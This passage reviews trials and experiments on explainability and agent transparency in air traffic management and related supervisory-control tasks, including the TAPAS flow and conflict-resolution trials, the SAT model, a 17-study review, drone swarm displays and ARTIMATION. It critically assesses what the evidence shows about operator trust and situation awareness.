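The European ATM Master Plan, which sets out how Europe intends to modernise air traffic management, grades automation by level. TAPAS tested levels 1 to 3. At levels 1 and 2, a person starts every action, and the system gives more support at level 2 than at level 1. At level 3, the system acts and the person monitors it.

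| Level | Mode | What the system did | What the flow manager did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | Showed the demand for each sector | Worked out the delays by hand |
| 2 | Collaborative | Proposed delays | Tried them in a "what-if" copy of the traffic, then published some or all |
| 3 | Automatic | Published its own delays | Looked afterwards at what had happened and why |

At level 2, an explanation can help the manager decide whether to accept a proposal. At level 3, the delay is already in force, so an explanation can only help the manager understand it or decide whether to step in.

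### Three days in June

The flow trial lasted three days in June, probably in 2021. It ran six scenarios from busy days in July 2019 on INNOVE, a EUROCONTROL simulator of the system that manages traffic across Europe. The managers concentrated on Madrid's airspace, while the agents solved for all of Spain at once.

According to Valle and colleagues, the traffic came from outside the network's training and test data. This made the trial more realistic, but in the earlier computational tests the network had needed some retraining to do well on an unfamiliar day. Neither account gives the number of hotspots left after each exercise, so readers cannot tell how good the solutions the managers had to judge were.

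The accounts also differ on how long the managers had to get used to the tools. Kravaris and colleagues say two days, while Valle and colleagues say that training took up the first day and testing the rest. This matters because one of the main findings compares behaviour in training with behaviour in operation. In both accounts, "operation" began within two days of when the managers first used the system.

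Kravaris and colleagues count eight exercises in total, fewer than three per mode on average. The traffic also varied, so a mode could look better simply because it was tested on easier traffic.

The researchers observed the managers over their shoulders, gave them questionnaires on situation awareness, automation and workload, and interviewed them afterwards. Neither account includes the number of participants, the names of the questionnaires or any scores. Kravaris and colleagues say that the number of operators limited them to a qualitative analysis, and that tools at such an early stage did not require formal metrics. They stress the participants' expertise, which makes the comments valuable, but readers can't tell how many people they mean when they write that "users indicated" something.

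### Solving hotspots by hand, together and automatically

In manual mode, managers solved small overloads efficiently but found it very difficult to deal with every problem, even in Madrid's airspace alone. The task was harder than their usual job, in which a manager regulates a sector and EUROCONTROL's Computer Assisted Slot Allocation system (CASA) calculates the delay for each flight. The manual exercises did not include CASA, so managers had to calculate the regulations themselves. Any improvement with the agents' help may therefore have come partly from getting back a kind of automation they already have at work.

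In collaborative mode, managers could solve more complex hotspots, but when they accepted only some of the proposed delays, the result did not always work. The earlier example of a sector that admits two flights an hour shows why. A, B and C are due after ten o'clock, and D and E after eleven. Suppose the system proposes moving C to the hour after eleven and D to the hour after noon, which is otherwise empty.

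| Delays accepted | Entries 10:00–11:00 | Entries 11:00–12:00 | Entries 12:00–13:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | Hotspot at ten |
| C only | 2 | 3 | 0 | Hotspot at eleven |
| D only | 3 | 1 | 1 | Hotspot at ten |
| C and D | 2 | 2 | 1 | No hotspot |

D was not in a hotspot, so a manager might reasonably reject its delay, but this would replace the old hotspot with a new one. A manager in Madrid faced a further difficulty because some of the proposed delays may have relieved sectors elsewhere in Spain.

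The two accounts of this problem differ. Valle and colleagues write that managers had to implement a whole solution or none of it, while Kravaris and colleagues say that managers could select part of a solution but could not count on that part working. Perhaps the software allowed partial selection, but the managers found it of little use.

A failed selection shows that at least one of the rejected delays mattered, but others may have been unnecessary. Kravaris and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that these failures prove the proposed measures were necessary.

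The managers wanted more control over this process. They asked to be able to accept measures for some flights, look at the new situation, and then request further solutions for whatever remained. The system would have to keep the accepted delays fixed while the agents for the other flights chose again.

In automatic mode, the system handled most small and medium overloads efficiently, but its solutions to severe or long overloads caused very high delays. Managers relieve such overloads partly by changing how the airspace is divided into sectors, whereas the agents could only delay flights or limit their altitude. A clear explanation might have helped a manager notice this limitation, but it would not have made the delays acceptable.

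### Explanations in training and in operation

The managers said the visual display helped them maintain situation awareness. They could generally find what they needed, and they considered the explanations appropriate. But they said that getting to the explanations was sometimes "somehow obscure" and that the display contained too much detail, including a step-by-step record of how the algorithm had reached its solution. They did not expect to consult this record while managing live traffic, but thought it would probably be useful in training and certification.

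Their behaviour was consistent with this. Managers explored the explanations with interest while learning the system, but consulted them considerably less when they ran the scenarios as operational exercises. However, when a solution was complex, dealing with several constraints at once across a large area, they did turn to the detailed views to find out why something had happened.

Kravaris and colleagues describe a flight that was delayed although it was not in any hotspot in the original schedule. Delays to other flights had created a hotspot on its route, as happened to flight D. D's decision tree cannot show that C's delay caused the hotspot. To discover this, the manager has to compare successive versions of the schedule, using the step-by-step detail that otherwise seemed excessive.

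It would therefore be better to hide the detail until a manager asks for it than to remove it. It would also help to let managers go directly from a puzzling delay to the step where the hotspot appeared.

It is less clear why managers used the explanations less in operation. Valle and colleagues think that once users understood the system's approach, they did not need to question it further. But managers may also have been short of time, lost interest as the novelty wore off, or found the explanations too hard to reach. A record of which explanations each manager opened, and what they were trying to find out, would help distinguish these possibilities.

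### Asking for sectors instead of flights

The agents decide flight by flight, but flow managers usually work on one sector at a time. They therefore asked to see what a solution would do to each sector, along with statistics such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also wanted explanations that covered many decisions together, and said these would increase their confidence in the solutions.

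A useful explanation might be that twelve flights have to wait to clear a hotspot at ten, and three others have to wait because delaying those twelve would create another hotspot at eleven. To produce this explanation, the system would need to compare versions of the schedule or rerun it with some of the delays removed. Adding up the reasons in the individual trees would not be enough. Kravaris and colleagues leave open how much detail such a summary should contain. Valle and colleagues add that managers liked being able to trace a solution from the summary to the flights involved.

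Managers also wanted assurance that the system would not favour any airline or country. They would accept its global approach as long as it guaranteed fair "game rules".

Each explanation covers only one flight, so the explanations are poorly suited to checking whether some airlines receive more than their share of delay. The inputs that Kravaris and colleagues describe do not include the airline, but an airline that mostly flies at busy times could still receive more than its share. Comparing average delays by airline would be a start, though it would be fairer to compare airlines on flights with similar routes and departure times.

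### Keeping aircraft apart

The second trial concerned aircraft already in the air. In this trial, a conflict was a predicted breach of minimum separation, meaning that two aircraft would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and within 1,000 feet vertically.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on paths that cross at right angles. If the second reaches the crossing point 30 seconds after the first, they will pass about 2.8 nautical miles apart, which is a conflict. A one-minute gap would increase that distance to about 5.7 nautical miles, which avoids the conflict.

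*Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the system used in the trial. It receives new radar positions and flight plans every 30 seconds. It projects level flights ten minutes ahead, along the flight plan if the aircraft is following it and along the current course if not. Each flight is an agent with 32 options. It can change altitude by one level, turn by 10 or 20 degrees, change speed by about 7 knots, head straight for one of its next four waypoints, or continue unchanged. Turns and speed changes last between 30 seconds and three minutes.

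In the example above, slowing the second aircraft by 7 knots for three minutes would put it only about a third of a nautical mile further behind. That is far too little, so the agents would need a turn or an altitude change.

All the agents share one network, as in the flow system, but here the network also receives information about the flights with which an agent is in conflict, such as the time until they are closest. It decides how much weight to give each of these neighbours using a method called attention. It computes a score *s* for the agent itself and for each neighbour, then converts the scores into weights:

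weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

The sum covers the agent and its neighbours. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When a flight has several conflicts, the system can show which neighbours received the most attention in a heat map of the weights. The heat map identifies other flights, which the flow system's explanations do not. But a large weight does not prove that the neighbour changed the decision, for the same reason that a wide chord in MARLens does not.

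Vouros and colleagues trained the agents on real traffic in a sector near Barcelona. After training on 36 scenarios, their best model resolved 90% of the conflicts in six new ones. It had resolved 80.65% in training, which suggests that the new scenarios were easier or that six were too few for a precise figure. A version trained on 30 of the 36 scenarios in a single batch resolved 37.5% of the conflicts in the new ones.

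Even 90% would leave one conflict in ten for the controller. The trial also used a different airspace. Vouros and colleagues say the system also gave high-quality solutions outside Barcelona, but they report no figures.

### A table on the radar screen

Before the trial, controllers told the designers they wanted to know how the system had assessed a conflict, how the possible actions ranked, and what each action would lead to, including extra distance, deviation from the planned route and any new conflicts. Controllers have little time to read while separating aircraft, so the designers aimed to show only what was necessary and let controllers ask for more.

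The main display was a table of conflicts. For each, it listed the aircraft involved, their altitudes, the separation they were expected to breach, and when the conflict would begin, when the aircraft would be closest and when the conflict would end. Red bars showed severity, which combined the degree of the breach with how fast the aircraft were approaching each other. If an earlier instruction had caused the conflict, another column showed that instruction. A similar column would have helped a flow manager asking about flight D.

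A second table ranked the possible instructions for each flight by how likely they were to resolve the conflict. A map showed the conflict in separate horizontal and vertical views.

The system had no decision tree or other component to explain why the network preferred one instruction to another. Valle and colleagues describe the system as making the situation transparent rather than explaining the model.

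The trial lasted three days and covered two Madrid sectors above 34,500 feet, one at a time. It used traffic from three days in June and July 2019. A person played the pilots, and the controllers worked without the planning colleague who would normally assist them. The display first ran on a second screen. The researchers later moved it onto the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because they did not have to look away from the traffic.

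Controllers quickly understood the table and said they needed little or no extra training. They considered the conflict alerts and proposed actions very useful. The map added little to what they could already see on the radar. Controllers could hide columns, and thought that in practice they would probably keep only a few:

- the identity of the aircraft
- the time until the conflict
- the separation at the closest point
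- the best solution
- when or where the flight should return to its planned route

They also preferred to see one recommended solution, with the option to look for others. The ranked list apparently gave them more choice than they wanted while working, although it was based on what controllers had requested beforehand. People may find it hard to judge in advance how much information they will use under time pressure.

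Some of their criticism was about the recommendations themselves. Controllers said the system should take account of an aircraft's performance, including how high it can fly, and follow basic rules such as descending a flight that already plans to descend. Vouros and colleagues had acknowledged that their model ignored differences between aircraft. The controllers identified this gap without seeing an explanation of how the model worked, probably because they knew what a sensible instruction looked like.

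Controllers tended to accept instructions they disagreed with if the instructions resolved the conflict. This may have been sound judgement, since several instructions can be equally safe, or it may have been deference to the machine. An experimenter could test this by including recommendations that resolve the immediate conflict but cause another one five minutes later, and counting how often controllers accept them.

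### Staged malfunctions and lost skills

Controllers thought levels 1 and 2 were feasible, but disagreed about level 3. They worried most that someone who only monitors traffic would gradually lose the ability to control it. If the system then failed in a complex situation, the controller might be unable to take over safely. They wanted the system to warn them when it was malfunctioning, and said controllers would need enough training to regain control.

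The researchers tested such failures by making the system malfunction during level 3 runs. Each time, the controller noticed the problem, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues say they expected this because the participants were well trained.

The result is only partly reassuring, because Valle and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the type of malfunction or how long controllers took to notice it. The type matters because a system that stops giving instructions is much easier to catch than one that occasionally gives a plausible but unsafe instruction.

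The test also could not address the fear that controllers would lose their skills. The participants regularly separated aircraft in their jobs, and three days of monitoring would not have weakened that skill. A study of skill loss would have to follow controllers over months of automated work, or compare groups who regularly practised manual control with groups who did not.

### Reliable results or good reasons?

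Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations. In their view, users build trust mainly by using a system that keeps giving good solutions, and they can quickly lose it after one serious failure. They also think that seeing the effects of a solution before deciding helps users more than an explanation does. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded from two other projects that an effective system does not necessarily need to be transparent.

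In the flow trial, the comparison with CASA best supports this view. Flow managers rely on CASA every day, although it is a "black box" to them. Valle and colleagues say the managers trust it because it solves the imbalances. The managers likewise thought level 3 was feasible for their work without many explanations, provided the system proved effective.

However, managers trusted CASA even though the actual regulations left many hotspots unresolved, as the counts for July 2019 showed. They may not regard every excess over 110% of capacity as a failure, particularly since they can leave some problems to be solved on the day. Their trust may also have other sources, such as years of experience or the fact that a manager decides which sector to regulate.

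CASA is also easier to trust than the neural network because it follows a simple, familiar rule, regulating flights roughly in the order they will arrive. A manager who doesn't know how CASA calculated a particular delay may still know what kind of delay to expect. The neural network has no such rule, and its behaviour can change when its developers retrain it.

The second trial provides less evidence about explanations than the conclusion suggests. Controllers said they needed little additional explanation, but their display did not explain the network's choices, so they were judging something they had not tried. Their opinion is still informative because they know how little time they have, but they did not compare explanations with reliable results.

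The flow trial included explanations, but no group of managers worked without them. The effect of the explanations can't be isolated, because each change of mode altered who made the decisions. To measure that effect, researchers could have given managers the same proposals with and without explanations, and compared how often they accepted good proposals and rejected bad ones. A third version could have provided only a preview of the consequences.

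The published results also include no objective measure of situation awareness. A manager who says that a display helped may be right, but researchers could have checked with SAGAT, for example by asking which sector would become overloaded next. The managers' own ratings cannot be compared across the modes either, because CASA is missing from the manual runs and there are no scores from the questionnaires.

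The distinction between previews and explanations is also partly a matter of terminology. A manager who sees in a preview that C's departure on time would produce a hotspot at ten has learned a reason for delaying C, without a description of the network. Users seem to have placed less value on the list of conditions from a decision tree, with some justification, since those conditions may not reflect how the network actually decides.

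Kravaris and colleagues emphasise explanations more than Valle and colleagues do, although the two groups share members. They agree that trust depends mainly on the quality of the solutions, but add that suitable explanations must help build it. This view fits the managers' behaviour at least as well. They may have stopped consulting the explanations because the explanations had already helped them trust the system during training.

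### What the project reported afterwards

SESAR JU, the public-private partnership that funded TAPAS, said after the flow trial that the results had helped confirm that explainability is "a key element to develop trust". That is hard to reconcile with the later conclusion that users need trust more than explanations. SESAR JU's project summary, *TAPAS*, states that air traffic controllers need a deeper understanding of the system's solutions than people in less safety-critical roles, but controllers in the second trial were content with very little explanation. The summary also lists improved situation awareness among the benefits, but the published evidence for this consists of participants' opinions and the researchers' observations.

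Project coordinator José Manuel Cordero describes "impressive user acceptance" in *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results. He also says that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add value, and users then have to trust the underlying logic. According to the article, trainers and industry representatives took part alongside controllers, so some of the feedback may not have come from people who would use the tools at work.

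CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project until November 2022, makes a more modest claim about the technology's progress. It states that TAPAS fully reached technology readiness level 1 and partly reached level 2, on a scale that runs to 9 for systems proven in operation. It also mentions verification against objective criteria, but neither of the two papers gives such results for situation awareness. CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System* lists a separate validation report intended to combine the feedback and data from both trials.

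The project turned its findings into principles for transparency in air traffic automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expressed interest in using the project's work on higher levels of automation in the next edition of its AI guidelines. Small trials can therefore influence official guidance well before anyone has tested the tools in operation.

CRIDA has continued to build simulations for research on how air traffic staff work with automation. SESAR 3 JU's *CODA D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025) describes a platform for a later project, CODA, including how researchers prepare scenarios, run simulations and collect human factors data. It describes the equipment for a trial and adds no evidence on the TAPAS displays.

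## Does showing operators more about the agents improve situation awareness?

Showing operators more about the agents sometimes improves situation awareness, but there is stronger evidence that it improves decisions. In controlled experiments, people who saw more of an automated agent's plans and reasons were often better at telling its good advice from its bad advice, usually without extra workload. Only about half of the studies that measured situation awareness found an improvement. Participants typically supervised one agent or a few vehicles, and the experiments with hundreds of agents used simulated robots that followed fixed rules.

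Unlike the TAPAS trials, however, these experiments compare people doing the same task with more and less information on the screen.

### Plans, reasons and predictions

Agent transparency is how much a display shows about an agent's plans, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Many designers follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model has three levels, illustrated here with flight C from the earlier example.

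| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's status, goals and plans | C will wait 20 minutes |
| 2 | Its reasons | Three flights are due in an hour that has room for two |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | C's wait will probably overload the hour from eleven |

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues note in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) that the model draws on Endsley's account of situation awareness. But Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, while Chen's describe what a display shows about the agent. A flow manager could know why C is waiting and still overlook a thunderstorm about to close the sector. Asking participants only about the agent's plan would therefore mainly test whether they had read the display.

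In TAPAS, the conditions from the decision trees were level 2 information, and the preview of a solution's effects was level 3. Valle and colleagues thought that the previews helped users more than the conditions did. Few experiments can test this idea directly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 studies, all of which increased transparency by adding to the information already shown. This design can show whether predictions help people who already have the reasons, but not whether predictions alone would work just as well.

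### An adviser that is wrong three times in eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block for each level of transparency.

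In each block, the agent was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The experimenters set this error rate, so the advice was apparently scripted rather than generated by a trained network. Someone who always took the first-choice plan would have been right in five of eight missions.

Participants performed better as transparency increased. They also trusted the agent more and found the system easier to use, while their workload and response times did not rise. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. They measured performance, trust, workload and usability, but not situation awareness, so their experiment does not show whether the participants who made better decisions were also more aware of the wider situation.

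Showing uncertainty had less consistent effects in related work. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the interface also showed uncertainty. This may be a good result, since people should not trust doubtful advice more just because they are told it is doubtful. In another evaluation of a vehicle interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, yet performance improved and people relied more on key parts of the interface, so judging the display by usability ratings alone might have led a designer to remove helpful information.

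### What 17 studies found

van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers to find their 17 studies. About half the studies concerned military tasks, and the rest covered cars, aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics. The reviewers grouped them by what the participants had to do.

| Participant's role | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to an agent's proposals | 6 | One study, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better decisions, but response times varied |
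| Supervising an agent and intervening | 5 | Improved or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Improved or unchanged | Mixed | Little data |

The review does not sort the studies by whether the agents learned their behaviour, followed rules or followed a script. Its results therefore apply to automation in general, but they may not hold for learned agents because their mistakes can be harder to anticipate.

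Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, and none found that transparency reduced it. In one that found an improvement, a helicopter crew worked with unmanned aircraft using a display that added symbols for the agent's reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Awareness improved on SAGAT's questions but not on SART's self-ratings. This was the only study of awareness among people responding to proposals, the role closest to TAPAS's collaborative mode, so the evidence for better awareness in that role comes from one experiment whose two measures gave different results. SAGAT is the better measure, for the reasons given earlier, but the finding needs to be replicated.

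Only two studies found that showing operators more increased their workload. In one, each look at the display lasted longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, a robot described its actions in text, and people who received longer messages reported more workload. Most of that increase came from a question about physical demand, and the researchers attributed it to the extra reading.

Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed nuclear operators show how much display design can matter. In the first two, the display showed the activity of the automatic controls beside the components they controlled. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken messages told them which equipment had failed and why.

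In the third experiment, an agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant, and operators could follow its work on separate displays. Their situation awareness did not improve, and they noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra displays took attention away from the plant. Similarly, controllers in the second TAPAS trial preferred to have the information on the radar screen.

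The reviewers could not combine the results into an average effect because the studies reported their statistics in such different ways. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 studies used students or other non-specialists. Only four used people the reviewers counted as experts, who in two of those studies were car drivers.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later addressed the shortage of professional participants in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, which asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload. This is evidence that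 experienced operators can benefit too, but the navigators interpreted only one kind of system, and a screen with thousands of agents makes different demands.

### Eight hundred drones or four symbols

Roundtree and colleagues studied much larger groups, with one person supervising four collectives of 200 simulated drones each. The drones followed rules instead of learning their behaviour. The rules were modelled on how honeybees choose a new nest, in which scouts inspect possible sites, return to the group and recruit others.

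Each collective had to find the most valuable target within 500 metres of its base, move there and then choose again. The operator could influence these choices and had to stop two collectives from moving to the same target. One display showed every drone, while the other showed each collective as a single symbol that indicated how many of its drones were undecided, favoured a target, had committed to it or were on their way.

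The group symbols improved performance and narrowed the differences between operators with different abilities. This makes sense, because an operator could command only a whole collective and needed to know how much support each target had. With 200 separate dots, the operator would have had to estimate that support from the dots' movements.

The result may not apply to flights, because the drones in a collective are interchangeable and flights are not. A flow manager who saw only a sector total would miss a flight like IBE3340, with its 100-minute delay. The experiment therefore supports starting with a summary of each sector, as TAPAS does, but it does not support removing the individual flights.

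Other swarm experiments, which Roundtree and colleagues review, also suggest that the best display depends on the task. Showing the swarm as an abstract shape worked worse than showing individual robots when people had to guide the swarm to some places and keep it away from others, perhaps because the swarm's exact edge mattered. Abstract shapes worked as well or better when people had to recognise the swarm's overall structure, or when bandwidth was limited.

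One of these experiments offers good evidence that level 3 information helps. Operators controlled a swarm despite a communication delay, which normally made them perform worse. When the display predicted where each robot would be 20 seconds later, they did as well as operators who had no delay.

### Adding predictions to the symbols

However, operators using the group symbols relied heavily on pop-up windows for details, which cluttered the screen, and sometimes told a collective to abandon a target it had already abandoned. Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams redesigned the symbols and added predictions in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (2024).

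The simple version used a tick, a dash or a prohibition sign to show whether a command would help, make little difference or do harm. The detailed version showed how the command would change support for a target and the collective's chance of choosing the best target. Twenty-five people used both versions to supervise four collectives of 200 rule-based drones. The table also includes results from the earlier experiment, in which different people used the original symbols.

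| Average result | Original symbols | Simple predictions | Detailed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that chose the best target | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Correct answers about what would happen next | 90.2% | 59.8% | 63.8% |
| Abandon commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of abandoned targets that were the best one | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |

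Situation awareness scores were much lower with the new displays than with the old ones, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. Bhagat Smith and colleagues had also made the task harder, by keeping at least four targets available for every decision, and changed some of the questions. For example, instead of asking whether a particular collective was likely to choose a target, they asked which collective could choose the best target fastest. A guess is right half the time on a yes/no question but only a quarter of the time when there are four collectives to pick from.

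The evidence that the new displays improved understanding has a similar weakness. Bhagat Smith and colleagues emphasise that people using them were much less likely to abandon the best target, but they measured this as a share of all abandoned targets, and people using the original symbols abandoned very few. Multiplying the last two rows of the table suggests that people abandoned the best target roughly 4 times per 100 decisions with the original symbols, 7 with the simple predictions and 17 with the detailed ones. These estimates are inexact because they are products of averages, but they give no sign that the new displays made this mistake rarer.

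The comparison between the two new displays is fairer because the same people used both. More detailed predictions did not significantly improve awareness, even on questions about the future. The predictions may have been too poor to help. Bhagat Smith and colleagues calculated them with a simple rule based on each collective's current state, and acknowledge that this may have been inaccurate for such an unpredictable system.

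### Controllers who preferred the answer alone

Some of the clearest evidence against showing operators more comes from ARTIMATION, a European air traffic project. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) tested three displays on nine professionals with more than ten years' experience in air traffic control. They watched simulated aircraft come into conflict and judged the system's solutions.

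The system used a genetic algorithm instead of learned agents. The algorithm generated many possible sets of flight paths, scored them and kept mostly the best. It then combined and altered these to produce new ones, and repeated the process. The score depended on how long conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions the controller had to give.

The first display showed only the chosen solution and the instructions for carrying it out. The second added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, the last moment at which the controller could act, and sometimes an alternative solution.

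| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it chose this solution (easy cases) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it chose this solution (hard cases) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

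Hurter and colleagues conclude that more explanation increases situation awareness and trust, but the awareness ratings barely support this. Across nine participants, the difference between average ratings of 3.00 and 3.22 is two points in total, so one person could have produced it by answering 5 instead of 3. Participants also rated their own awareness, and were not asked factual questions to check it.

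Explanations did not make people feel that they understood the reasons better. On hard cases, where an explanation should be most useful, the average rating was the same for all three displays. Hurter and colleagues also say that explanations did not make decisions less efficient, but participants rated the display without explanations highest on all four questions about work performance.

Eight of the nine preferred that display, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said a controller has "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Four saw no need for the system when only two aircraft were in conflict, but thought it could help with larger conflicts.

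The particular drawings may partly explain the poor result. The heat map made it hard to see which aircraft were in conflict, and it used red, which controllers associate with a need for immediate action. A clearer explanation might have worked better. But controllers also objected to reading any explanation while working, and said that explanations belonged in training, briefings and debriefings. The flow managers in TAPAS behaved similarly, even though they had more time.

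The SESAR Joint Undertaking has published a white paper that combines lessons on explainable AI from five projects, including ARTIMATION, TAPAS and MAHALO. Each lesson should be applied only to the kind of task it came from. For example, a nine-person study of drawings for urgent conflicts gives little reason to withhold a preview from someone planning the next day's traffic.

### A shared map with ellipses

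Operators especially need to know how uncertain agents are when the agents report things the operators cannot see. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learned agents to build a shared map of a battlefield in StarCraft II.

Each agent sees only part of the map. It compresses what it sees into a short list of numbers and sends this to the others. Each agent combines the messages it receives with its own observations and information it already had, then predicts the position and condition of every unit, including enemies. During training, the algorithm compares these predictions with the true state of the game and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

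To draw the map for a person, the program averages the agents' predictions of each unit's position. It then puts an ellipse around the average, sized by how much the predictions differ. For the horizontal direction, the spread is

σₓ = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / N )

where xᵢ is agent *i*'s prediction, x̄ is the average and N is the number of agents. The program does the same for the vertical direction.

Suppose five agents place an enemy tank at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 on the horizontal scale. The average is 10 and the spread is about 0.6, so the ellipse is narrow. But if the tank is actually at 18, all five agents are wrong by at least seven units, and the narrow ellipse makes their estimates look reliable.

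The agents are likely to make the same mistakes because they all use the same network and exchange messages. Sur and colleagues describe the ellipse as showing both uncertainty and consensus, and an operator could easily mistake the agents' agreement for accuracy. A designer could check whether the ellipse is accurate by counting how often it contains the true position.

The map also had errors that ellipses around positions do not show. It could show destroyed units as alive for a few moments. In one example, it displayed four enemy units, two of which were already dead, and missed another that was still alive. Sur and colleagues reduced these errors by adding a penalty for them during training. In an example from TigerClaw, a battle scenario designed by Army experts, predictions of enemy positions beyond the agents' sight were also inaccurate.

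Sur and colleagues describe the map as human-interpretable, but they did not test it on operators, so its effect on situation awareness remains untested. They state that they "do not consider human operators" and assume that autonomous machines receive the messages. Their experiments measure how accurate the predictions are and how often the agents win, and the results show that the map can help the agents.

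### Why the findings differ

Time pressure explains only part of the disagreement. The ARTIMATION controllers felt they had no time to read, but the nuclear operators also had to deal with faults promptly, and they responded faster when they could see more. The information they used was beside the component it described, so they did not have to search for it. An explanation can save time if it answers a question the operator already has, but it can waste time if the operator has to work out what it means.

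Expertise matters for a similar reason. A student directing unmanned vehicles may learn from the display which facts are relevant, while an experienced controller can already see at a glance how two aircraft will cross. Experts have more to gain when the agent has information they cannot easily work out, which in air traffic planning might be the effect of C's delay on a sector two hours later. A study will therefore probably understate the value of transparency to experts if it uses only simple conflicts, and may overstate it if it uses only novices.

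The agent's reliability also affects the result. When an adviser is wrong in three missions out of eight, people often have a chance to benefit from checking its reasons. If it were wrong once in a thousand decisions, they would spend a lot of time reading explanations of good advice and might stop reading before the mistake came. Experiments with frequent errors can show whether people are able to spot a mistake, but they provide little evidence about whether people would still be looking for one after months of reliable service.

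ARTIMATION measured awareness with self-ratings, while the drone experiments used questions with correct answers, so their results could differ even if the participants understood their situations equally well.

### Does transparency make people accept wrong advice?

The available experiments suggest that transparency usually helps people reject bad advice. In three of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people with more information accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Other studies found no difference in decision accuracy, and none found a decline.

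Measuring acceptance and rejection separately is important because overall accuracy can hide an increase in misplaced trust. An agent might be right in five out of eight missions, as in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, with a backup plan that is correct whenever the first choice is wrong.

| Invented operator | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Missions decided correctly |
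|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 50% | 5.5 of 8 (69%) |
| Trusting | 100% | 70% | 5.9 of 8 (74%) |

The trusting operator makes more correct decisions overall but also follows more of the bad advice, so the cautious operator might be the better choice if one wrong plan could cause an accident. Higher trust is an even weaker sign of success. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people trusted the agent more when it showed more information, even though it was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. They may have trusted it more because they could recognise its mistakes, or because a detailed display looked competent.

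The other studies contain some warning signs. In one that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots who saw more of a flight planner's reasoning checked its proposals less. This saved effort if the display already contained the facts they would have looked up, but it was a risk if the reasoning merely reassured them. Some ARTIMATION participants feared that controllers who trusted the system would gradually start carrying out its suggestions without checking them and eventually lose their skills.

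Whether an explanation exposes a mistake also depends on the mistake's cause. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent made errors because it lacked information that the operator had, so seeing what the agent had considered could help the operator notice what was missing. A flow manager who knows that a runway will close could catch a similar error if the display listed the capacity that the agents had assumed.

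A mistake is harder to catch when the operator has no extra information and the network has learned to respond badly to unusual traffic. The TAPAS trees would list true conditions for a bad delay just as they would for a good one. A preview could reveal the error by showing the resulting hotspot, but only if its simulator did not have the same mistaken assumptions about the traffic as the network.
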